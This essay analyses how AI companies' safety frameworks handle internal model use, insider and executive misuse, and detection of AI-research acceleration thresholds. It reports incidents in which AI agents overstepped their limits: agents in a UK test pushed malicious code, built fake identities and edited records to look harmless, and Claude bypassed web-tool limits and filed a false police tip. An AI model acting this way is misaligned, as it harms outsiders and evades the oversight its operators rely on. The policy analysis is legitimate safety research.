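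Far fewer people can use a model inside a company than outside it. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would attempt mass murder with an AI model's help. A product with a billion users would reach about 1,000 such people. Even without background checks, a company with 5,000 employees would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of employing one.

Google applies similar reasoning to small groups of trusted testers outside the company. It may skip its full capability assessment when it gives them a model, provided its governance body accepts the remaining risk.

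Employees are also easier to check than customers. Google currently considers insider misuse at its misuse thresholds "effectively addressed by our baseline controls (such as background checks and access restrictions)". It is watching for future risks of this kind but requires nothing further for now. Google doesn't explain in the framework how it reached this assessment of insider misuse.

An employee who wanted to use the model without the company seeing would have to steal the weights, and security rules already cover theft. For its biological and cyber thresholds, Google recommends security that may include a dedicated insider-risk team, identity checks for staff with sensitive access, and a search of the training data for signs of tampering.

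Some staff also need a model that doesn't refuse. They have to know what the unfiltered model would say about weapons before they can build a filter for those questions, and they have to let the model hack in order to measure its hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, switches off developers' filters for this reason. AISI's *Incident Report* calls this common practice in frontier evaluations. Anthropic even exempts some trusted outside users from its biological filters.

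A broader trigger would also give reviewers too much routine work. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because of concerns about biological weapons. If this step had also required reviewers to check every internal use of the models concerned, they would have spent most of their time on tasks like bug fixes and job adverts, and would probably have got into the habit of approving everything.

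An internal-use duty need not cover every internal use. Google's rule for AI research capability applies only to high-risk internal deployments, and a company could limit a rule for biological capability in the same way, for example to staff who use a model with its refusals removed. Anthropic's earlier policies paired the biological threshold with controls on staff, which suggests that companies can manage the burden.

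Other industries don't treat a small, vetted workforce as a sufficient safeguard either. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, for example, also have few staff, all of them vetted. Stix and colleagues looked at rules for biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides, and found recurring limits on access and use inside the organisation.

### An employee with permission

Background checks make a company less likely to hire someone dangerous, and access restrictions reduce the number of people who can reach the model, but neither limits what an authorised person does with it.

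Suppose a chemist on a safety team is allowed to test filters using a version of the model without refusals. Over several months, the chemist also uses it to plan a weapon. The access restrictions have worked as designed, and nobody has stolen anything. The chemist's questions look much like the ones the job requires, so a colleague might miss the misuse even when reading the logs closely.

That also assumes somebody keeps the logs and searches them. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to search its development records for suspicious behaviour by employees, but only as part of its response to the research threshold, not the biological thresholds.

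Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry show the same difference. Under them, a developer at each threshold should make a strong argument that certain people or systems won't cause a catastrophe.

| Threshold | Whom or what the argument must cover |
|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and fairly small teams who use the company's products or steal the weights |
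| Help with new types of chemical or biological weapon | Well-resourced groups who use the products, or who steal or tamper with the weights |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The AI systems themselves |
| Automated research | Outside users (including teams backed by leading states), thieves, the AI systems, and "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" |

Employees appear explicitly only in the last row. There, Anthropic points out that internal tools may be less restricted than products and that an insider might modify a model without permission. It expects a developer to need an internal usage policy and enough controls or monitoring to stop people, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it.

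The same reasoning applies to a model that has crossed only a biological threshold. An internal tool without refusals is less restricted than the product, whether or not the model can automate research. To make a weapon, a malicious employee would need a laboratory and materials, but not a model that can replace a research team. The row on new types of weapon mentions "unauthorized access", which would cover an employee who gained access without permission but not the chemist, who had permission.

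Some protection from the older policy may remain. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections, which used to include controls on staff. But its current summary of those protections lists filters, controls on exempt users, red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence and security, and doesn't mention how employees use the model.

Anthropic's definition of automated research includes weapons development as well as AI, energy and robotics. In principle, a model that dramatically sped up weapons research would cross the threshold, and the recommendation about insiders would apply. But Anthropic's evaluations for this threshold focus on AI research for now, and both of its tests for whether a model has crossed it concern only AI research. A model that was brilliant at weapons research but mediocre at AI research would therefore meet neither test.

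Even Google's research review doesn't clearly cover misuse by employees. Google's example of good evidence is tests showing that neither "external threat actors" nor the model is likely to get around the safeguards. A sensible reviewer would presumably ask about employees too, since Google lists misuse among the dangers at this level, but the framework doesn't require it.

Hacking is probably a larger gap than biology, because an employee can carry out a cyberattack from a desk. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview, a model with advanced offensive hacking abilities, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic may well have supervised its staff closely during that time, but its current policy still has no threshold for hacking ability that would require it to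 review such use.

Maheshwari and colleagues want a developer to write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would include signs of insider threat, which the company would share mainly with regulators in confidence, because publishing them could show a malicious employee where the checks were weak. California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice already call for frontier developers to plan for risks from internal use and report on them, so the law may already cover risks that the companies' frameworks leave out.

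The companies' public analyses of misalignment don't fill the gap on misuse by employees. Anthropic's first sabotage report (2025) excludes any threat in which deliberate harm by people plays a central role. That is reasonable in a report about misaligned models, but readers learn little about what a malicious employee could do with the same models.

There doesn't seem to be a public case of an AI company's employee using an unreleased model to build a weapon or mount a serious attack. This is some evidence that ordinary controls work, but it is fairly weak, because the public would hear of a case only if the company noticed and disclosed it, or if the police got involved.

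### When the insider runs the company

Access restrictions are least useful against the people who set them. A chief executive can authorise a secret project, decide who knows about it and exempt it from monitoring. The small-numbers argument is also weaker here, because a company's few leaders each have far more power than a typical employee.

Stix and colleagues want to prevent a company's leaders from secretly building up power, so they propose internal usage policies that determine who may use the most advanced systems and under what conditions, with access depending on need and perhaps on security clearance. Their main scenario involves an intelligence explosion, so research ability is a natural trigger for safeguards against it.

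Leaders who want to abuse a company's power normally need engineers to build and run the operation, and any of those engineers could refuse or tell a journalist. AI agents weaken this check because they can do the work of people who might have objected. Anthropic therefore has a decent reason to raise the subject of the chief executive at its research threshold, because fewer people could refuse once models can replace the company's researchers.

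But that check could weaken sooner in other kinds of work. With the help of one or two loyal engineers, a few executives might use a model that was excellent at hacking to read a rival's email or spy on their own staff, even if it wasn't good at AI research.

Google's third misuse threshold, for harmful manipulation, has a similar problem. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in important situations, enough to cause severe harm. Internal use is exempt here too. Google also recommends only moderate security for the weights, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse.

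People can't easily defend themselves against a model they don't know exists. If a company used it to run a public influence campaign, Google's rules might count that as external deployment. But a chief executive could use the model privately to prepare for meetings with ministers, investors or the company's own directors. Google describes this threshold as exploratory and the research behind it as new, so the exemption may be provisional.

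Anthropic has some general controls on its leaders. It gives the final, unredacted version of each Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient who doesn't answer to the executive in charge of the policy. If the complaint is about that executive, one of the available recipients must be a board member. Anthropic also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

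These measures would make it harder to hide a powerful model from the whole company. They would do less to stop a leader from using a known model for a purpose the policy doesn't cover. The reporting procedure is for breaches of the policy, and it isn't obvious which part of the policy a chief executive would breach by using a hacking model against a competitor. An employee could still complain to the board or the police.

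Criminal law and boards of directors already exist to deal with executives who misuse a company's money, data and staff, so a sceptic could argue that no special rule is needed. But boards and prosecutors can act only on what they find out, and a rule requiring records of what leaders do with a model would help them. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there is no public evidence either way on whether companies use their internal systems with minimal scrutiny, which is a good reason not to assume that they do.

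### The UK test of Mythos 5

A company with 5,000 employees might run a million copies of one AI model. Dangerous people are rare, and most of their colleagues aren't like them, but copies of a model share the same weights. If the model tends to get round obstacles, every copy has that tendency, so the company can't count on dangerous agents being rare or use background checks to screen them out.

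In late July 2026, AISI saw AI agents take actions outside their assigned task against real people and organisations. It had given the agents a hacking challenge, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately connected them to the internet and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. The agents took such actions in 10 of 122 runs, which covered seven models. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

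In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

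The worst attempts failed. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. However, it found that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on someone being careful.

AISI's security team discovered the problem on July 28, when it noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agents had been misbehaving since July 25. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action while a test is running.

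People disagree about how far these results apply to ordinary use. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing safeguards. He was more surprised that AISI hadn't restricted the network. AISI had also set up some runs wrongly, so the agent believed there was no solution within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

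The agents may also have thought they were attacking simulated people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the evaluation, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

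The simulation is a weak excuse because a model that wrongly concludes its targets aren't real could presumably make the same mistake during real tasks. AISI (2026) considers the findings relevant beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

A research threshold probably wouldn't have prevented the incident. Anthropic didn't announce that it had met its research threshold until November. Even if Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold by July, the duties would have concerned Anthropic's own reports and records, while the agents were running on AISI's systems.

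Google's approval rule would have come closer. Giving a model to AISI is an external deployment, so a Google model that had reached either a research threshold or the cyber threshold would have needed a review first. But AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the review would have helped only if someone had asked how AISI restricted its network and who was watching the agents.

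The incident better fits Google's lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness. Google defines stealth as the ability to circumvent basic oversight, and an agent that edits its record to look harmless is at least attempting that. This threshold triggers periodic assessments, which might have revealed the tendency in advance, though they wouldn't have stopped a particular test.

AISI concludes more broadly that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authorised scope "in an internal research or privileged-access setting", as well as from people who misuse public models. The test supports this, but it is better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they do it. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five, and that rate applies only to a difficult hacking task with the safeguards off.

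### Claude on real websites

Anthropic has published cases from its own work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
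- It used link-shortening services to get round limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields blank.

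Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". It notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

No research threshold would have covered the false tip, because Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models and is nowhere near able to replace a team of AI researchers. A biological or cyber threshold would probably not have covered it either, because filling in a web form takes almost no skill. The model could submit the tip because it had access to a live website and nothing stopped it from doing so.

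It isn't obvious that a safety framework should cover a false tip to the police. The frameworks are about catastrophes, and a false tip can be handled with ordinary engineering and an apology. The link-shortening cases did even less damage but are a little more worrying, because a model that gets around a limit on its web tool is doing, on a small scale, what a dangerous research agent would do to its monitoring. If stronger models with more access behave the same way, the consequences could be much worse.

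Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September, which all happened during tests. Anthropic traced four of those incidents to hacking evaluations built by the same outside partner. In these evaluations, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then scanned its records for similar cases. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the first stage of the scan had flagged and found no other incidents as severe.

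The company's response didn't depend on research ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. If it detects any of these, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier wouldn't necessarily catch a model that misused internet access its testers had meant it to have, as happened in AISI's test.

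The serious public cases therefore come from evaluations: the UK test, Anthropic's four hacking incidents and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. In August, AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic's October report adds evidence from internal use, but only of actions with minimal impact.

Evaluations are more likely to go wrong than everyday work because testers choose hard tasks, remove safeguards and may tell the model to attack something. But some internal use closely resembles the tests that went wrong. A company's security team might ask an agent to attack the company's network, using a model with fewer restrictions than customers get and real permissions instead of simulated ones. Under Google's rules, this use needs no prior approval if the model has reached only the cyber threshold.

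### Which gaps are real?

The table compares what protects a company when its model has not crossed a research threshold.

| Internal risk | Main protection | How serious is the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee steals the weights | Weight security | Small at Google, whose recommended level covers insiders. Larger at Anthropic if it still excludes sophisticated insiders, as it did in 2025 |
| An employee uses a biology model to plan a weapon | Vetting and access restrictions | Real, but few people could exploit it |
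| An employee uses a hacking model for an attack | Vetting and access restrictions | Real, and easier to exploit |
| An executive directs a model in secret | Boards, whistleblowers and the law | Real, and the hardest to close |
| A misaligned agent attacks the company's own network | Google's stealth threshold, OpenAI's hacking rule, Anthropic's reports on highly trusted AI systems | Partly covered |
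| An agent attacks outsiders during a test | Sandboxes and monitoring | Real in the written frameworks, smaller in practice since August |
| A weak model misuses a website | Ordinary engineering controls | Probably not a matter for a safety framework |

Google's judgement about baseline controls is most convincing for junior staff and biology. Few employees would want to make a weapon, fewer have the laboratory skills, and many of those who need an unrestricted model work in teams that try to prevent misuse. A company could reasonably decide that formally reviewing all such work isn't worth the delay, as long as it keeps good logs of who uses the unrestricted models.

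The judgement is much less convincing for executives, because they can change the baseline controls. Anthropic has identified this problem more clearly than Google has. It recommends controls that bind even the chief executive, but ties that recommendation to a threshold based on AI research. The recommendation would therefore not cover an executive with a model that was superb at hacking but only average at research.

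Critics are right that the research trigger misses many of the risks from models that act on their own, but the companies' other rules cover some of them. Anthropic's entry on high-stakes settings fits a security agent fairly well because, besides reliance and access, it requires only a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. However, the entry covers only sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, so an attack like the one on the open-source project would probably not qualify.

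General controls have mattered more than any threshold in the incidents so far. Ordinary network monitoring set off AISI's alarm, and Anthropic's new classifier doesn't depend on a model's research ability. A company can protect itself well with such controls without mentioning them in a framework.

The disadvantage is that a company can also drop a general control without telling anyone. Anthropic's board has to approve any change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company has to publish the new text and a record of the changes by the day the new version takes effect. If Anthropic switched off a monitor that no policy or report mentioned, outsiders might learn of it only after the next incident.

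## Can anyone tell in time that a research threshold has been crossed?

A company can't quietly drop a published threshold as easily as an unpublished control, but its duties under the threshold begin only when somebody decides that the company has crossed it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI define the crossing differently, and each makes that decision itself.

### How each company defines a crossing

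All three companies look for AI that can do their researchers' work, and for AI progress that has become much faster.

| Company | AI can do the researchers' work | AI progress has sped up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost | The company observes or expects twice the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research |
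| OpenAI (Critical level) | It has a "superhuman research-scientist agent" | A model causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |
| Google | A model can fully automate the work of any team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Google has used a model to develop AI, and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

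Anthropic and OpenAI treat either column as enough. Google has a separate level for each, and acceleration is the lower one.

The replacement tests differ mainly in cost and scope. If a company's researchers cost $1 billion a year and AI could do all their work for $3 billion, that would meet Anthropic's test but be too expensive to meet Google's. But Anthropic's models would have to replace its whole research staff, while Google's test refers to "any team", which could mean every team or just one.

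In Anthropic's example for the speed test, a developer in an ordinary year might use three times as much computing power as the year before, and algorithms that are three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold scale-up in one year, rather than an 18-fold one.

More generally, if progress runs at *s* times its usual pace, the scale-up in a year is 9^s. If computing power still supplies only a factor of 3, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 3^(2s−1), which means improving at 2*s* − 1 times their usual pace.

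| Overall pace | Scale-up in one year | Time for a year's ordinary progress | Pace of algorithmic progress, if computing power grows as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 9 times | 12 months | Usual |
| 2 times | 81 times | 6 months | 3 times |
| 2.5 times | 243 times | 4.8 months | 4 times |
| 5 times | 59,049 times | 2.4 months | 9 times |

The last column shows that a threshold's strictness depends on what the company measures. The first version of Google's framework gave a tripling of algorithmic progress as an example of its lower research level. With the numbers in Anthropic's example, that is the same threshold as Anthropic's doubling of overall progress, even though a tripling sounds stricter.

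### A 2.5-fold speed-up under three frameworks

Suppose a company has made progress at 2.5 times its 2024 pace for six months, mainly because of AI tools. That amounts to 15 months of ordinary progress in half a year, but its models still can't replace a team of researchers. Has the company crossed a research threshold?

A company whose progress has sped up 2.5 times has probably crossed the threshold in Anthropic's policy, which is a doubling, but the result depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares its pace with the rate it would have expected without much help from AI, and also with the fastest rate it ever achieved without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose an index of model ability used to rise by 10 points a year on average and now rises by 25. If it once rose by 13 points a year for three generations without much help from AI, the speed-up under the policy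 is only 1.9 times. Anthropic must also think that the trend, if it continues, is likely to lead to still greater acceleration. A company that expected the gains to level off could therefore decide that it had not crossed the threshold.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company would not be at the Critical level. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and says a fivefold speed-up would cut it to four weeks, which implies it originally took about 20. At 2.5 times the pace, it would take eight weeks, so progress would have to double in speed again to reach Critical. The company would probably be at OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, which requires tighter security but no safeguards on internal use.

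Google's framework doesn't say how large an increase in speed counts as "substantial." A reviewer who read the word in its ordinary sense would say that a company with a 150% increase had reached the acceleration level, but a governance body could wait for a threefold increase without contradicting the text.

If the company had only forecast this speed-up for the following year, it would not meet Google's acceleration level, which requires that progress has already sped up. Anthropic's policy would still apply, because it covers a doubling that the company expects.

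### Why the review can come after the use

Google's acceleration level is a lagging indicator. It applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", so it can be seen only after the acceleration has happened.

Suppose researchers at Google start using a new model in January. It helps them build a better model by May and another by September, and the scores of those two models show that progress has become faster than its earlier trend. In October, Google concludes that the January model reached the acceleration level, and from then on its governance body has to approve any high-risk internal use. By then the model has been used in research for nine months, and if it was misaligned, the review comes too late to prevent it from influencing either of the later models.

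OpenAI labels its fivefold test a lagging indicator. If the "several months" it requires means three, the company will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it meets the test. OpenAI therefore pairs the test with what it calls a leading indicator, the superhuman research agent. A company could in principle detect such an agent by testing it before giving it any research to do. But this indicator would miss an acceleration caused by weaker models that help human researchers without replacing them.

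Google's testing schedule creates another delay. Google requires a full capability assessment before a model's first external deployment, but staff can start using the model before that assessment. When Google updates the model, it checks whether the new version's abilities have grown enough to need another full assessment, but this rule also applies to versions it plans to deploy externally. If Google kept a model solely for its own researchers, these rules would never require a full assessment.

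Google may well test such a model anyway, and may test more often if progress speeds up, but it decides when.

### Can a developer rely on watching its own progress?

Google says it may use information about its own progress, as well as formal tests, to judge whether it is near its AI research levels. This is its reply to the worry that its tests will miss something, since it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into using a model for AI research than it does itself. Google has to test conservatively for help with biological weapons, because outsiders who want such a weapon might put far more effort into getting help from a model than Google's testers do.

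This is a good way to avoid underestimating a model, because thousands of engineers using it on real projects will discover more than any set of test questions. It helps less with timing, because the engineers produce the evidence through the same use that needs reviewing.

A company could shorten the delay by looking at how its researchers work instead of waiting for the next model's scores. For example, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with it.

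Even if the figure is right, doubling researchers' output would far from double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms. In this model, a company would need nine times as much labour to improve algorithms three times as fast with the same computing power. Because algorithmic progress is only part of overall progress, that increase in labour would roughly double the overall pace in Anthropic's example. Doubling labour would raise it by only about 20%.

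Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, adds that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. She estimates that Anthropic would by now need roughly ten times as much labour to keep progress at twice its old speed, though she considers the figure very uncertain. A company should therefore see large changes in its researchers' working lives well before it reaches a threshold based on progress, and those changes could serve as a warning if the company could measure them.

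Asking researchers is not a very reliable way to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. In February, Anthropic used a staff survey to help show that its models posed very little risk from automated research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about risk because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and a questionable framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended better surveys and more use of leading indicators. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before full automation, which is the case a progress threshold is supposed to catch.

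### What METR found at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure such an acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

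METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. Choosing which experiment to run next is not such a task, and METR is uncertain how far the gains carry over to it.

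Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
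| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the top row understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. METR also found that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers could mean that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

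Outsiders would have seen a smaller change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that an estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards was about 1.7 times, and that it rose to about 1.9 once METR added recent internal models. With public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its usual pace. The unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. METR dated them by when most employees got access, which is also the most relevant date for a duty on internal use.

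METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, and if the pace of progress had doubled, AI's share of the increase would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That would be enough under Anthropic's policy, which requires only that AI research tools plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

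In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Still, under Cotra's simple model, a twelvefold increase in labour would slightly more than double overall progress, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. The polls and the index are therefore at least compatible, though their figures look very different.

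The estimate is so close to the threshold that nobody could say with confidence which side Anthropic was on. Better tests may not solve this soon. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning its best models get nearly everything right and the scores have little room to rise. METR's wider tests of public models run into difficulty too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting both stronger and harder to measure.

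When measurement is this rough, the result depends on the burden of proof. A company that counts a threshold as crossed unless it can show otherwise, as OpenAI did with hacking in February, would treat an estimate of 1.9 with an interval reaching 2.8 as a crossing, while a company that waits for clear proof could carry on.

### The redactions

Readers can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk but reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR also says that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, so publishing it in full might not have ended the argument.

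Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other developers. This is awkward but not unreasonable, because if the company has found a way to double the speed of AI research, publishing the details would spread the acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch. But a desire to protect commercial secrets would lead to the same redactions, and an outsider can't tell which motive mattered more. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for implementing its policy, gave both reasons and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

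METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

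### Anthropic's finding of November 10

Anthropic changed its public account of the acceleration several times in about three months, mostly in the prospectus for its planned share offering. Zinner compared the prospectus version by version.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August | Leading indicators suggest an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| October 26 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
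| November 2 | It has failed to identify one in time in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | It doesn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has met the threshold, but this is uncertain |
| November 10 | It has met the threshold, based on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress |

Anthropic's admission of November 2 is the best evidence against relying on a developer to monitor itself. The company had staff working on this question, full access to its own data and a published policy on what to look for, but it still didn't notice an acceleration until afterwards.

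The August figure was also less reassuring than it sounded, because the private version of that month's Risk Report put the central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR calculated from the report's numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its review, METR judged it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. If the threshold had been crossed by July 15, Anthropic's finding came almost four months late, but the delay probably did little damage.

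The statements of November 9 and 10 are consistent. The first is about what a single model can do, and Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. The second is about the company's pace across models, including models that don't exist yet.

Anthropic could make its finding on November 10 because its policy covers a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. This is an advantage over Google's wording because a forecast lets a company prepare. According to the filing, much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators", so a company that waits for them will always be responding to work its researchers have already finished.

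The disadvantage is that outsiders have even less to check. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts but could not describe them. Cotra thinks Anthropic didn't need a forecast, because METR's report suggests that it had already crossed the threshold on observed progress, which would mean that Anthropic described a late finding as an early one.

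### What a measure of progress can miss

AI could do much of a company's research without crossing a threshold based on acceleration. If something else, such as a shortage of easy discoveries, slowed progress about as much as AI sped it up, the overall pace would stay steady.

Anthropic considered this case when it revised its threshold in July. It decided that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that if other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, the trend may continue. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration, which requires each round of progress to speed up the next, but less sense as a safeguard against sabotage. A model that does half the research has the same opportunities to corrupt its successor whether or not progress is speeding up.

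A company could also check whether its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, is falling faster than it used to. Suppose that, from one generation of models to the next, the loss began to fall seven times faster than before and continued to do so for several months.

Although seven is more than five, this wouldn't show that the company had passed OpenAI's Critical test. That test concerns the time between generations of models, and the same drop in loss may not always bring the same gain in ability. The test also requires an AI model to have caused the improvement, while a falling loss could come from better data, more computing power or people's ideas.

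One big advantage of loss is that a company can measure it during a model's training, before anyone gives the model a research task or releases it. If researchers learned how loss relates to ability, loss could give much earlier warning than benchmark scores do.

### What happened at Anthropic next

The finding did not immediately change how Anthropic's staff could use its models. The company said it was still assessing the data and that further reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who followed only the safety policy would have missed it.

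Anthropic may find later judgements harder to make. It warns in its prospectus that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work. The people judging how much of the research AI is doing would then depend partly on AI systems for that information.

### A company judging its own trigger

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve each Risk Report, and that official also decides how to interpret the policy. Both help run the company whose research might slow down if a threshold is crossed.

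A company's incentive to find that it hasn't crossed a threshold depends on what it would have to do if it had. OpenAI would have to halt development at its Critical level until it had specified safeguards, so its leaders have a strong reason to doubt ambiguous evidence. Google would have a smaller burden, reviewing high-risk internal uses. Anthropic's burden is the lightest because its policy mostly requires it to explain itself, which may partly explain why it was the company that declared a crossing. A stricter duty protects people better once it applies, but it also makes a company less willing to admit that the threshold has been crossed.

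Anthropic also had reasons to disclose the finding. A company whose research is speeding up may attract investors, and a company selling shares can be sued if its prospectus leaves out something important. Whatever Anthropic's reasons in November, the finding first appeared in a document written under securities law, so the safety policy alone might not have led Anthropic to disclose it.

The company can also change the definition. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April and again in July 2026, and explained in the policy's changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision took effect a week before July 15, by which METR later thought the threshold might already have been crossed. The revision ruled out one way of meeting the threshold just as the company's own estimate was approaching two. It also settled a real question, and there is no evidence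 that Anthropic timed it to avoid a crossing.

An outside evaluator only partly solves this problem. METR's staff could say publicly that the August report understated the acceleration, and that they thought it plausible the threshold had been crossed earlier. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it had warned of this before the report came out. But METR had access because Anthropic had granted it, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Another company that expected an unwelcome answer could simply not invite an evaluator.

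## What else could trigger duties on internal use?

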